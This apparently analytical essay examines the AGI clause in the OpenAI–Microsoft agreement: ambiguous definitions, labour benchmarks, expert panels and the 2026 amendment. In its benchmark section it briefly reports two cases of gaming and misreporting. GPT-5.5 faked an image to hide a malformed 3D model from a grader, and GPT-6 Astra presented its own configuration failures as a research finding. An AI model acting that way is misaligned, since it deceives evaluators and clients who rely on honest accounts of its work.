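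The directors kept some power over safety. Zico Kolter, who leads the board's four-member safety committee, told Fortune (2025) that the committee could still request delays to a model's release until OpenAI had taken certain precautions. California's agreement with OpenAI gave Kolter the right to observe every meeting of the company's board. The committee could therefore try to hold back a dangerous AGI system at OpenAI, but whether it could stop Microsoft from releasing one depended on the meaning of "appropriate safety guardrails". The companies did not say who would decide which guardrails were appropriate.

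## Could an expert panel have verified AGI?

The October 2025 agreement gave an expert panel the job of verifying AGI, but the companies published no method for it. They kept their existing definition, which in the 2019 contract was "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". In December 2026, honest experts could have tested the same OpenAI model against that definition and disagreed about the result because they interpreted it differently. The best measurements of paid work still pointed towards rejecting a claim of AGI.

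### Sixteen versions of one definition

Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* compares the definition to a US Supreme Court justice's remark about obscenity, "I know it when I see it". A panel would have needed a more precise test than that, but each of the definition's four main phrases has at least two reasonable readings.

| Phrase | One reading | Another reading |
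|---|---|---|
| "highly autonomous" | Finishes a job alone once a person has described it | Finds the work, runs it for months and corrects its own mistakes |
| "outperforms humans" | Beats the typical worker in that job | Beats experienced professionals |
| "most" | More than half of all tasks | More than half of all wages |
| "economically valuable work" | Work done on a computer | All paid work, including physical work |

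An experiment by Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, shows how a panel's verdict could depend on its definition of "autonomous". In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), Mollick asked Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of the owner's time a month. The model screened 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sellers about planned park and water projects. It then read the public agendas of 201 local governments to produce the first issues. Mollick stopped the experiment before the launch and guessed that the business would need a few hours of human work a week. A panel could call the model highly autonomous if it only required the model to finish an assigned job, but not if it required the model to run the business.

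To judge whether a model "outperforms humans", the panel would have had to decide which humans to compare it with. A model might draft contracts better than the average lawyer but worse than a good one. By 2026 many lawyers also drafted with AI, so the panel would have had to decide whether to compare the model with people working without it.

The Charter does not specify whether "economically valuable work" includes physical work such as nursing, plumbing and driving. In *AGI*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, defines the term as AI that automates "the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level", including projects that last for months. This definition is easier to meet than the contract's because it excludes physical work, but harder to meet in two other respects.

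With two readings of each phrase, the panel could have applied 16 different tests. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, ran a similar exercise on the claim that current AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. The claim passed under definitions based on performance, failed under three other kinds, and was indeterminate under economic definitions because there was no evidence of AI replacing enough labour. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did the scoring alone, so the exercise is more useful as an illustration of the problem than as a measure of its size.

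### A share of tasks or a share of wages

Suppose an economy consists of 100 tasks that take an hour each. Sixty of them pay $20 and forty pay $80, so workers earn $4,400 in total. One AI system outperforms people at all the $20 tasks and none of the $80 tasks. Another does the reverse.

| System | Share of tasks | Share of wages | AGI if "most" means tasks? | AGI if "most" means wages? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
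| Better at the $20 tasks | 60% | 27% | Yes | No |
| Better at the $80 tasks | 40% | 73% | No | Yes |

Both readings are defensible, since counting tasks fits the ordinary meaning of "most work" and counting wages gives some weight to the word "valuable". OpenAI would have argued for whichever reading its model passed, and Microsoft for the other. The system that is better at the higher-paid tasks looks more like the AI of 2026, which was strong at programming but could not clean a hotel room.

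### Tests built from paid work

OpenAI researchers built one of the closest tests to the Charter definition. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,320 tasks from 44 mostly digital occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, which would take an expert seven hours on average. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals compared a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6 percent of these comparisons. In later results, the top model reached roughly 74 percent.

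A panel could have mistaken that 74 percent for proof of "most". The figure includes ties, in which the model did not outperform the person. Workers in the 44 occupations earn $3 trillion a year, less than a third of all US wages, so even a perfect score would cover a minority of paid work. The prompts also supplied all the context needed for each task. Patwardhan and colleagues left out physical work and tasks that require talking to other people, unwritten know-how or a company's proprietary software. Together, these make up a large part of most jobs.

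Proper verification also takes a lot of labour. Graders in the study made nine comparisons per model on each of the 220 tasks, and each comparison took more than an hour, so one model needed about 2,000 hours of expert time. The graders agreed with one another only 71 percent of the time. A handful of panel members could not have done this work themselves in a few weeks and would have had to commission it.

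The Remote Labor Index (RLI), by Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), is a harder test. It uses 240 complete freelance projects, such as animations, floor plans and product designs, for which people had already produced the finished work. Human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the original. The best agent passed on 2.5 percent of projects. Like GDPval, the index excludes physical work and projects that need conversation with a client.

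Scores have since risen quickly. Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8 percent by mid-2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic published scores of 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2 and 20.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Hinchcliffe, *The Looming Labor Cliff*, 2026). Anthropic competes with OpenAI and chose which results to publish, but the gap between the two scores is large.

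The result on this index would also depend on whether work is measured by tasks or by wages. The median project cost $200 and the average cost $632.60. An agent that completed only the cheaper half of the projects would have earned at most about 16 percent of the total pay. With one more cheap project, it would have completed most of the projects for less than a fifth of the pay.

The Center for AI Safety also built an automated judge to replace the index's human evaluators and tuned it on older models. For GPT-5.5, a newer model, the judge reported a success rate of 17.9 percent, while humans found 6.25 percent. In one project, GPT-5.5 had produced a badly malformed 3D model of a bathroom and used an image generator to fake a good-looking picture of it. A judge had to open the 3D file to notice. A panel that relied on OpenAI's summary of its results, or on an automated grader, could have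 overestimated a model's success rate by a factor of nearly three.

Even a high score on both tests would have been incomplete evidence of AGI. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, expected progress on them to track real usefulness, but thought the tasks were too self-contained to show that AI could do a whole digital profession. An accountant who can complete every exercise in a training course may still need to learn which clients tend to send the wrong files.

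Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticise GDPval in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* for choosing its occupations by their share of GDP. Their benchmark, GDPx, covers fields where they expect frontier AI to matter most, such as chip design, biology and quantitative trading, and omits government and real estate. This is a sensible way to compare the newest models, but it would have been a poor choice for the AGI clause. A panel that tested only the work AI was expected to transform would have left out much of the work the definition covers.

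### Tests of general ability

Other researchers measure cognitive ability without considering the economy. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It divides cognition into ten areas, including mathematics, reasoning, vision and memory, each worth 10 percent of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 57 percent. Both got zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from experience.

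This method is clearer than the contract's definition, but it measures something different. Hendrycks and colleagues say they measure human-level AI, not "economy-level" AI. A model with perfect scores in nine areas and no long-term memory would score 90 percent and fall short of their definition of AGI, but it might still do most office work if it kept good notes. A model could also score 100 percent by matching an educated adult in every area and still be unable to do the work of a surgeon or a tax lawyer, because most educated adults can't either.

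Google DeepMind researchers proposed a graded scale for AGI in 2023. Its five levels run from "Emerging", which roughly matches unskilled people, to "Superhuman", which outperforms everyone, and the researchers rated the chatbots of that time as Emerging. Most earlier ideas of AGI correspond to the next level, "Competent", according to Aguilera Briones. The scale separates how well a system performs from how many kinds of task it can do, while the contract's definition uses the single word "most" for both. OpenAI's unpublished Five Levels paper took a similar approach. A graded scale would have helped the panel describe a model, but the companies would still have had to choose the level that ended Microsoft's rights.

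ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, tests how efficiently a system learns by having it play unfamiliar games and work out the rules and the goal without instructions. Every frontier model scored below 1 percent at launch. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 percent on the standard setup and 99.9 percent with an adapter made for OpenAI's models that preserves their hidden reasoning between moves, as Buntz reported in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (2026). In November, ARC Prize, which runs the test, verified scores of 70.3 and 100 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra.

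Both scores are for the same model. OpenAI could reasonably have argued that customers use its models with such software, so the panel should test them that way. Microsoft could have replied that an adapter built for one company's models makes the comparison unfair. The contract's phrase "a system" could be read to include or exclude the adapter.

| Test | What it measures | Early result | Later result |
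|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Self-contained professional tasks, wins and ties | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | About 74% (best model) |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects a client would accept | 2.5% (best model) | 41.3% (Fable 5.2), 20.8% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| *A Definition of AGI* | Ten areas of human cognition | 27% (GPT-4) | 57% (GPT-5) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Learning unfamiliar games | Under 1% (all models) | 70.3% standard, 100% adapted (GPT-6.2 Astra) |

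### The case a panel would have heard in December 2026

Suppose the October 2025 agreement had stayed in force, and OpenAI had declared GPT-6.2 Astra to be AGI in November 2026.

OpenAI could have begun its case to the panel with mathematics. In September, about 10,000 of its agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a $1 million prize. Its models also proved the local smoothing conjecture, open since 1991. By then, AI agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. It also quoted Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation as saying that the model had beaten the human baseline for efficiency on 96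 percent of ARC-AGI-3's levels.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had already come close to making the argument. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September, he told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, and he ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, connected the claim to the Charter's wording. But Brockman also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Asked whether he was formally declaring AGI, he said the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Nothing in the contract appeared to depend on his answer by then, whereas a panel would have wanted test results.

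Some of the year's most impressive results would not have helped OpenAI, because they came from Anthropic's models and the panel's job was to verify a declaration about OpenAI's. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude in November, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics. Microsoft could also have questioned whether 10,000 agents working together were "a system" or a workforce.

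The main argument against verification would have been about breadth. Mathematicians earn a tiny fraction of the world's wages, so a model could outperform all of them and still be far from outperforming people at "most" work. Proofs are also unusually easy to check, since a computer can confirm each step. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan described a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Most paid work has no equivalent of a proof checker. Clients judge an advertisement by looking at it, for example, and their opinions may change.

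Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI progress, tested six models on 11 tasks drawn from its staff's work, including designing graphics and drafting short articles. The best two, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the standards that Epoch would apply to an employee. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) write in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the work on every task would have been rejected or sent back for revision. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that needed judgement. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it set the output limit so low that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer, then presented the failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

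Epoch had already removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first attempt. The sample therefore leaned slightly towards work that AI still did badly. It was also small and came from a single employer. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch later tested these newer models and reached the same verdict, with neither meeting its standard for employees. In the same month, Kan and colleagues ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on GDPx but thought it poor at software engineering, one of the jobs AI was thought to have mastered.

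On this evidence, the panel should have rejected the declaration. OpenAI's best case depended on the easier reading of nearly every phrase. That meant counting only computer work, measuring it by the number of tasks, treating ties as wins and giving the model full instructions in advance. OpenAI would have failed by a wide margin if the panel had included physical work, or if it had required the model to finish whole projects to a client's standard, which GPT-6 Astra did for about one freelance project in five.

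A panel's rejection of an AGI claim might not have lasted long. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5 to 41.3 percent in a little over a year, and it would not be surprising if a model passed half the projects in 2027. The panel would then have lost its easiest reason for rejecting the claim and would have had to decide what the definition meant.

### Experts and arbitrators

Companies often agree in advance to let a specialist settle a technical question. When one company buys another, for instance, the final price may depend on how much stock was in the warehouse on the day of the sale, and the contract may let an independent accountant decide that amount. Lawyers call this expert determination. The expert can investigate and rely on their own knowledge, and usually decides within weeks, often without a hearing.

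An arbitrator is closer to a private judge. Each side presents evidence and arguments, and the arbitrator can rule on what the contract means as well as on the facts. Arbitration laws let the winner have a court enforce the decision almost like a judgment. An expert's answer binds the parties only because they promised in the contract to accept it, so the winner may have to sue for breach if the other side refuses.

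Courts rarely overturn an expert's decision for being wrong. In the English case *Jones v Sherwood Computer Services*, an accounting firm determined the sales figure that set a company's price. The sellers thought the firm had left out sales it should have counted. The Court of Appeal refused to reopen the figure because the firm had answered the question the parties asked it. A court would intervene if the expert had answered a different question or acted dishonestly.

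In *Penton Business Media Holdings v. Informa* (2018), the Court of Chancery in Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, explained that an expert normally decides a specific factual dispute within their field, and decides legal questions only if the contract gives them that power. Under that rule, a panel could normally decide whether GPT-6.2 Astra completed 520 out of 1,000 tasks, but it would need authority from the contract to decide whether "most" refers to tasks or wages, because that is a question about the contract's meaning.

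This could have caused the AGI panel serious trouble. Its members would presumably have been AI experts, but much of the dispute would have been about the wording of the definition. In an ordinary expert determination, the loser could have argued in court that the panel had exceeded its authority by deciding a legal question. An arbitration panel could have interpreted the definition too, but it would have needed a lawyer among its members and probably many more months. The companies' published terms refer to an "independent expert panel" that verifies a declaration, which sounds more like expert determination, but contracts can mix the two.

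### Keeping the experts independent

Contracts usually protect experts' independence with fairly ordinary rules. The parties choose the experts jointly, or let a neutral organisation such as the International Chamber of Commerce choose if they can't agree. Candidates disclose their financial and personal ties. The parties split the fee and fix it in advance, so that no expert earns more for a particular answer, and neither side may speak to an expert without the other present. A contract can also require the parties to name the panel before any dispute arises, when neither knows which candidates would help it.

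Conflict-of-interest rules would exclude many qualified AI experts. Many of the people who understand frontier models best work for the companies that build them, own shares in those companies, or depend on them for research funding and access. A strict ban on owning Microsoft shares would be hard to apply, since Microsoft is one of the largest holdings in ordinary index funds and almost anyone with a pension owns a little. A workable rule would have had to limit how much an expert could own.

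Independence would also have been a problem for the tests. OpenAI created GDPval, one of the benchmarks most similar to the contract's definition. Aguilera Briones argues that anyone judging a definition of AGI should ask who wrote it, who profits from a particular verdict, who certifies the result and who can change the rules. GDPval's published method gives no sign of bias towards OpenAI, and an Anthropic model scored highest at launch. But a panel that accepted GDPval as the standard would have relied on a test written by one party to the contract.

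### Wind speed and drug approvals

Other industries have replaced vague triggers with measurable ones. Insurers, for example, use catastrophe bonds to pass on the risk of a rare disaster. Investors put up money and collect interest, and if the disaster happens, the insurer keeps some or all of the money. Some early bonds had disputable terms, and after a 2008 hurricane a reinsurer and its bondholders fought for five years over what their contract covered. According to Reuters, the market has since moved towards triggers that anyone can observe, such as the wind speed at a named location.

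A measured trigger settles disputes about what happened, but it can miss the outcome people care about. In July 2024 Hurricane Beryl badly damaged parts of Jamaica, but the country's $150 million catastrophe bond paid nothing because the storm's air pressure had not fallen low enough in the areas the contract specified. Insurers call this basis risk, the chance that the measurement and the loss do not match. The risk would be much larger for AGI because, while meteorologists know roughly how wind speed relates to damage, nobody has established how a benchmark score relates to a system's ability to do most of the world's work.

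Drug companies face a problem closer to OpenAI's, because the buyer and seller of an experimental drug often disagree about whether it will work. The buyer can pay less upfront and more later if the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves the drug by a certain date. The FDA reviews the drug regardless of the deal, so neither company has to appoint or pay a judge. A government agency that tested frontier models for its own purposes could have filled that role for AGI, but no agency certifies that a model outperforms people at most paid work.

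Even when a contract's trigger is clear, a company that can influence whether it is met can be tempted to do so. When Bristol-Myers Squibb bought the drug maker Celgene in 2019, it promised Celgene's shareholders an extra $9 a share, about $6.4 billion in total, if the FDA approved three drugs by set dates. The FDA approved one of them 36 days late, so Bristol-Myers Squibb owed nothing. Investors sued, alleging that the company had deliberately delayed the approval, which it denied. OpenAI would have had similar control over when it finished a model, which version it submitted and how hard it tried on the test.

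### What a better-drafted trigger would contain

The companies could have written a much clearer AGI clause without solving the philosophical problem of general intelligence. It might have had these terms:

- An outside organisation draws 1,000 tasks from across the economy, in proportion to wages in a fixed year, and keeps them secret until the test.
- The contract states whether physical tasks count, which professionals the system competes against and whether they may use AI.
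- The system gets the same instructions and access to colleagues as a person would, with a limit on cost and no other human help.
- Independent professionals grade the work blind, and a tie does not count as a win.
- The system passes if it wins at least 54 percent of the tasks.
- The test takes place every year on OpenAI's most capable model, released or not, whether or not OpenAI has declared AGI.

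The wages come from a fixed year so that work does not drop out of the sample as machines take it over and its price falls. The pass mark is above 50 percent because a system could win slightly more than half of a sample by luck. With 1,000 tasks the margin of error is about 3 percentage points, so a score of 54 percent would be good evidence that the system could win more than half of all such tasks. The same score would be weak evidence on the roughly 230 projects that Mazeika and colleagues use for scoring, because the margin would be more than 6 points.

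Such a test would be expensive by academic standards, but OpenAI and Microsoft could have afforded it. If each task took a professional seven hours and three graders spent an hour each, 1,000 tasks would take 10,000 hours. At $100 an hour, that is $1 million, excluding physical tasks, which would cost more to stage. In 2025, a 20 percent share of OpenAI's revenue came to about $2.6 billion, or $1 million every three and a half hours.

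Testing a model on a fixed sample of tasks would have had drawbacks. A developer can train a model for a known type of test, and Hong and colleagues list this among the reasons that benchmark scores run ahead of economic effects. Keeping the tasks secret would reduce this problem but not remove it, because OpenAI would still know the occupations and the format. The sample would also become outdated, and after ten years it would include jobs that hardly anyone did and omit ones that employed millions.

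The precise version would also let Microsoft keep its full rights to a dangerous system that won only 30 percent of the tasks. Under the vaguer original wording, a worried board could at least have tried to argue that the system was AGI.

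## Why did the clause end in April 2026, and what is left?

On February 27, 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said that their contract's definition of AGI, and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it, had not changed. Microsoft then considered suing OpenAI over a deal with Amazon. Two months after the February statement, the companies amended the contract, and their announcement of the new terms did not mention AGI.

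### The Amazon deal

The February statement came out on the day OpenAI announced its partnership with Amazon. According to *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026), Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI planned to buy 2 gigawatts of capacity on Trainium, Amazon's AI chip. OpenAI also made Amazon Web Services (AWS) the only outside cloud provider to distribute Frontier, its platform for managing AI agents.

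In their joint statement, OpenAI and Microsoft wrote that their existing agreements had always allowed for collaborations like the one with Amazon, and that Microsoft would still get a share of the revenue from OpenAI's partnerships with other clouds. They also said Azure would keep hosting Frontier and remain the only cloud for stateless APIs, which keep no record between requests, even when the requests came from OpenAI's work with Amazon.

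Much therefore depended on the meaning of "stateless". Suppose a retailer used Frontier on Amazon's cloud to run an agent that handled refunds. The agent would need a memory of each customer's case, which Amazon could store. But each time the agent had to decide what to do next, the software would send the case history to an OpenAI model. Microsoft could call that a stateless request and insist that the model run on Azure. OpenAI could reply that the request was part of a service with a memory, and that Amazon was free to host such a service. On Microsoft's reading, Amazon's product would run partly in a competitor's data centres, despite Amazon's $50 billion investment.

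Amazon and OpenAI said they were building a system that worked around the Microsoft contract (Jackson, *Could Microsoft sue OpenAI over $50bn AI deal with Amazon?*, 2026). Unnamed Microsoft executives reportedly thought the arrangement unworkable (Network World, *OpenAI’s $50B AWS deal puts its Microsoft alliance to the test*, 2026). On March 18 the Financial Times reported that Microsoft was considering legal action against both companies (Reuters, *Microsoft considers legal action over $50 billion Amazon-OpenAI cloud deal, FT reports*, 2026). Microsoft responded by quoting the joint statement's sentence about stateless APIs (Carey, *Microsoft Considers Legal Action Over $50 Billion Amazon-OpenAI Cloud Deal*, 2026).

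Microsoft's exclusivity lasted only until AGI, so OpenAI could also have declared that it had reached AGI. If the expert panel had verified the declaration, OpenAI could have sold its models on Amazon's cloud without any argument about APIs. The panel would probably have rejected the declaration, since the best AI agents of early 2026 still failed most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. OpenAI instead argued about the contract's wording and then renegotiated.

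There is no public record of OpenAI's board ever declaring AGI or starting to do so. In their February statement, the companies still described AGI as a question for the future. Microsoft would also have had little reason to consider suing over exclusivity in March if that exclusivity had already ended.

### The April 2026 amendment

Microsoft and OpenAI announced the amendment on April 27. The table sets the published terms beside those of October 2025.

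| Term | October 2025 agreement | April 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, non-exclusive |
| Where OpenAI can sell | Stateless API on Azure only, until AGI | Any cloud, but products ship first on Azure |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Same percentage through 2030, with a total cap |
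| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | A share of its sales of OpenAI's models | None |
| Microsoft's stake | Roughly 27 percent | "Major shareholder", no figure |
| Research IP | Until verification or through 2030 | Not mentioned |
| Models made after AGI | Licensed, with "appropriate safety guardrails" | Not mentioned |
| Microsoft's own AGI work | Compute thresholds until a declaration | Not mentioned |
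| Expert panel | Verifies a declaration | Not mentioned |

Microsoft's licence kept its end date but immediately became non-exclusive, so OpenAI can now license the same models to Amazon or Google. By negotiating, OpenAI therefore gained much of what a verified declaration of AGI would have given it.

OpenAI's products still ship first on Azure "unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support the necessary capabilities". Literally, this requires both conditions, so OpenAI would have to wait for Azure even if Microsoft could support a product but didn't want to. Foley takes the phrase to mean that Microsoft is unable or unwilling, which makes more sense.

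Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its sales of OpenAI's models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

### Is the clause dead?

Reporters concluded that the clause had been dropped, mainly because of that last phrase. Field (2026) wrote in *Microsoft and OpenAI’s famed AGI agreement is dead* that the clause "has officially been dropped", reasoning that technology progress "under any reasonable logic includes AGI". She added that there was no longer a panel and that OpenAI might never have to announce that it had reached AGI. Foley, The Decoder and Willison read the phrase the same way. None of them quotes either company confirming this, so their agreement rests only on how they interpret the same sentence.

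The sentence covers only OpenAI's payments. The Decoder also applies it to Microsoft's licence, which goes beyond its wording, although since October 2025 the licence had covered models made after AGI.

A better argument that the clause has ended is that a declaration of AGI would no longer change exclusivity, OpenAI's payments or the licence. Exclusivity already ended in April, the payments stop in 2030 or at the cap, and the licence to models and products runs through 2032 with or without a declaration. Brockman's remark in September that AGI was no longer tied to a contractual trigger is the closest thing to an official confirmation.

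Some of the October terms may still be in force. Companies that amend a contract usually keep the terms they don't change, and the announcement doesn't mention research IP, the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop its models. If that term still stands, the panel's only remaining job is to verify a declaration of AGI, which would end Microsoft's access to those methods. A declaration verified in January 2028, for example, would end it three years early. If the companies removed the link to AGI but kept Microsoft's right to the methods, its access presumably runs through 2030.

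What happened to the safety guardrails matters more. In October 2025 the companies applied them to models made after AGI, so someone had to decide when AGI had arrived to determine which models the guardrails covered. If the companies dropped the process for deciding that and kept the guardrails, nothing brings them into effect. If they dropped both, Microsoft can sell an AGI system on the same terms as any other OpenAI model. The companies could also have rewritten the guardrails to cover every model, but they would have had good reason to announce that.

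### Why the companies dropped it

The Amazon deal best explains the timing. The Decoder, citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's plan to sell on AWS was the immediate reason for the talks, and that Altman and Nadella negotiated the changes personally. The amendment settled the dispute by letting OpenAI sell all its products on any cloud.

But the companies could have settled it by ending Azure's exclusivity and leaving the revenue share to run until AGI. They also changed the revenue share, apparently for the reasons given in their announcement, where they said they wanted "flexibility, certainty" and wrote of "greater predictability".

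OpenAI needed to reassure investors. In March 2026 it told prospective investors, in a document resembling a share prospectus, that Microsoft supplied "a substantial portion of our financing and compute", according to The Standard's *OpenAI warns Microsoft ties pose risk ahead of potential IPO CNBC reports*. It listed a change to the partnership, or its end, as a risk. On June 8, six weeks after the amendment, OpenAI announced that it had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, though it said a listing "may be a while". It was by then valued at $852 billion, according to *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026).

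Before April, anyone valuing those shares had to guess when a panel would verify AGI. An example shows how much the guess mattered. The reported cap on OpenAI's payments is $38 billion. The forecast behind that report implies that OpenAI would otherwise have paid about $135 billion through 2030. Suppose it would have paid $7 billion in 2026, $14 billion in 2027, $25 billion in 2028, $37 billion in 2029 and $52 billion in 2030.

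| When the panel verifies AGI | OpenAI pays through 2030, October 2025 terms | OpenAI pays through 2030, April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | $21 billion | $38 billion |
| End of 2028 | $46 billion | $38 billion |
| End of 2029 | $83 billion | $38 billion |
| Not by the end of 2030 | $135 billion | $38 billion |

Under the old terms, OpenAI's bill could have been anything from $21 billion to $135 billion, depending on how an expert panel that the companies had not named applied an ambiguous definition. Under the new terms, the date of AGI does not affect the bill. OpenAI would reach the cap in about September 2028 in this example, and would have paid less under the old terms only if the panel had verified AGI before then. PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026) also expects the cap to take effect around 2028. PitchBook's analysts think OpenAI's valuation depends on the cap, because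 without it the company could not cover its costs before its infrastructure spending peaks.

The yearly figures are illustrative, and OpenAI would never reach the cap if its revenue stayed at its 2025 level. The point about uncertainty holds either way, because the companies chose a year and a sum of money to replace an event that nobody could date.

There is no report that investors asked OpenAI to remove the AGI terms, so the only evidence for this explanation is the timing and the companies' choice of words. It also overlaps with a simpler explanation, that both companies were tired of a term whose value they couldn't estimate. Microsoft couldn't know what its revenue share was worth because OpenAI might one day end it, though OpenAI couldn't rely on doing so because a panel might say no.

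Microsoft's right to be the only outside seller of OpenAI's models had probably lost some of its value too, since such a right is worth most when customers can't get anything as good elsewhere. Wes Miller, an analyst at Foley's firm, saw the amendment as an acknowledgement that neither company was "in a clear leadership position anymore". His colleague David Berry thought Anthropic was arguably the leader, and that Microsoft could now offer customers whichever models were best.

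The most likely explanation combines these. The Amazon deal forced the companies to renegotiate, and Microsoft lost its exclusivity. The revenue share was then the largest item that still depended on AGI, and a company preparing to sell shares had a strong reason to replace that condition with a date.

### What each side gave up

Microsoft gave up its exclusive licence and its position as the only cloud for OpenAI's API, and accepted a limit on what OpenAI would pay it. In return, Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own sales, and its income from OpenAI no longer depends on whether anyone declares AGI.

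Microsoft also had a reason to want OpenAI's products on sale everywhere. Foley reports that early in 2026 Microsoft disclosed a backlog of $625 billion in cloud orders, 45 percent of it from OpenAI. That share is about $281 billion, far more than OpenAI could pay out of its current income, so every sale OpenAI makes on Amazon's cloud helps it pay Microsoft.

OpenAI gave up the payments from Microsoft and the possibility of ending its own payments by reaching AGI. Losing that possibility was significant only if its executives expected AGI before late 2028 and expected a panel to approve the declaration.

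In October 2025, the nonprofit lost most of its power to keep AGI from Microsoft. In April 2026, a declaration of AGI lost its main financial consequences, and the companies announced nothing for the nonprofit in exchange. The nonprofit still gained indirectly, because it owns a large stake in OpenAI, and paying Microsoft less makes those shares worth more.

### What the companies have disclosed since

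The April amendment appears to be the current version of the agreement. Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report it signed on July 29, lists extensions of the partnership in October 2025 and April 2026, and none later. In the same passage, Microsoft wrote that it would keep receiving revenue-sharing payments and that it held rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, "including models and infrastructure". The passage does not mention AGI or research methods, although the word "including" means the rights could cover research methods too. Elsewhere in the report, Microsoft warned shareholders that arrangements of this kind can end in "early termination or renegotiation".

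The two companies remain closely connected. Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the year to June, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft’s AI business is booming*, much of it for computing. Around the time that figure came out, Jay Parikh, who runs one of Microsoft's engineering groups, told staff to use OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by default in GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, to get more value from what the company had already spent.

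On the day OpenAI announced its June filing, Altman published a statement of the company's goals, which included giving "everyone on Earth a personal AGI" (Fortune, 2026). Three years earlier, he had told the Senate that AGI technologies were reserved for the nonprofit to govern. The goal of a personal AGI for everyone could well serve the mission, but it treats AGI as a product, unlike the 2019 clause.

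### The nonprofit's powers under the California memorandum

Since April 2026, the nonprofit's influence over powerful systems has depended on its control of the company and on a safety committee. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) gives the clearest public account of both. It records what OpenAI promised so that the state would not object to its restructuring, and is dated October 27, 2025, the day before the new agreement with Microsoft.

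| Power | Who holds it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Appoint and remove the company's directors | The nonprofit's board | While the nonprofit holds its special class of shares |
| Approve a change to the company's mission or a sale of material assets | The nonprofit | While it holds those shares |
| Require safety measures or halt a release | Safety and Security Committee | For any model or AI system |
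| Obtain staff, research and models free of charge | The nonprofit | When it reasonably needs them for its mission |
| Receive 21 days' notice | California's attorney general | Before the nonprofit consents to a change of control or mission |

None of these powers depends on a declaration of AGI, so the committee could stop a dangerous model that fell well short of AGI. The AGI clause did not cover such models. The memorandum mentions AGI only in passing, for instance in a promise to reduce the risks that AI and AGI pose to teenagers.

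The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit, and its chair, Zico Kolter, is not allowed to sit on the company's board. OpenAI promised a contract between the nonprofit and the company that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can halt a release even when the model falls within OpenAI's risk thresholds. The company's directors may consider only the mission when deciding safety and security issues.

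OpenAI also addressed an old weakness, that the independent directors had depended on management to tell them what the company had built. The company must now give the nonprofit the employees, research access and models it reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what that means, the nonprofit's board decides. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much the nonprofit has asked for.

Unlike the AGI clause, these promises have an outside enforcer. The attorney general is a party to the memorandum, can take a dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to review some major transactions. OpenAI cannot end the memorandum without the state's written consent. Its senior staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and the company must report publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year.

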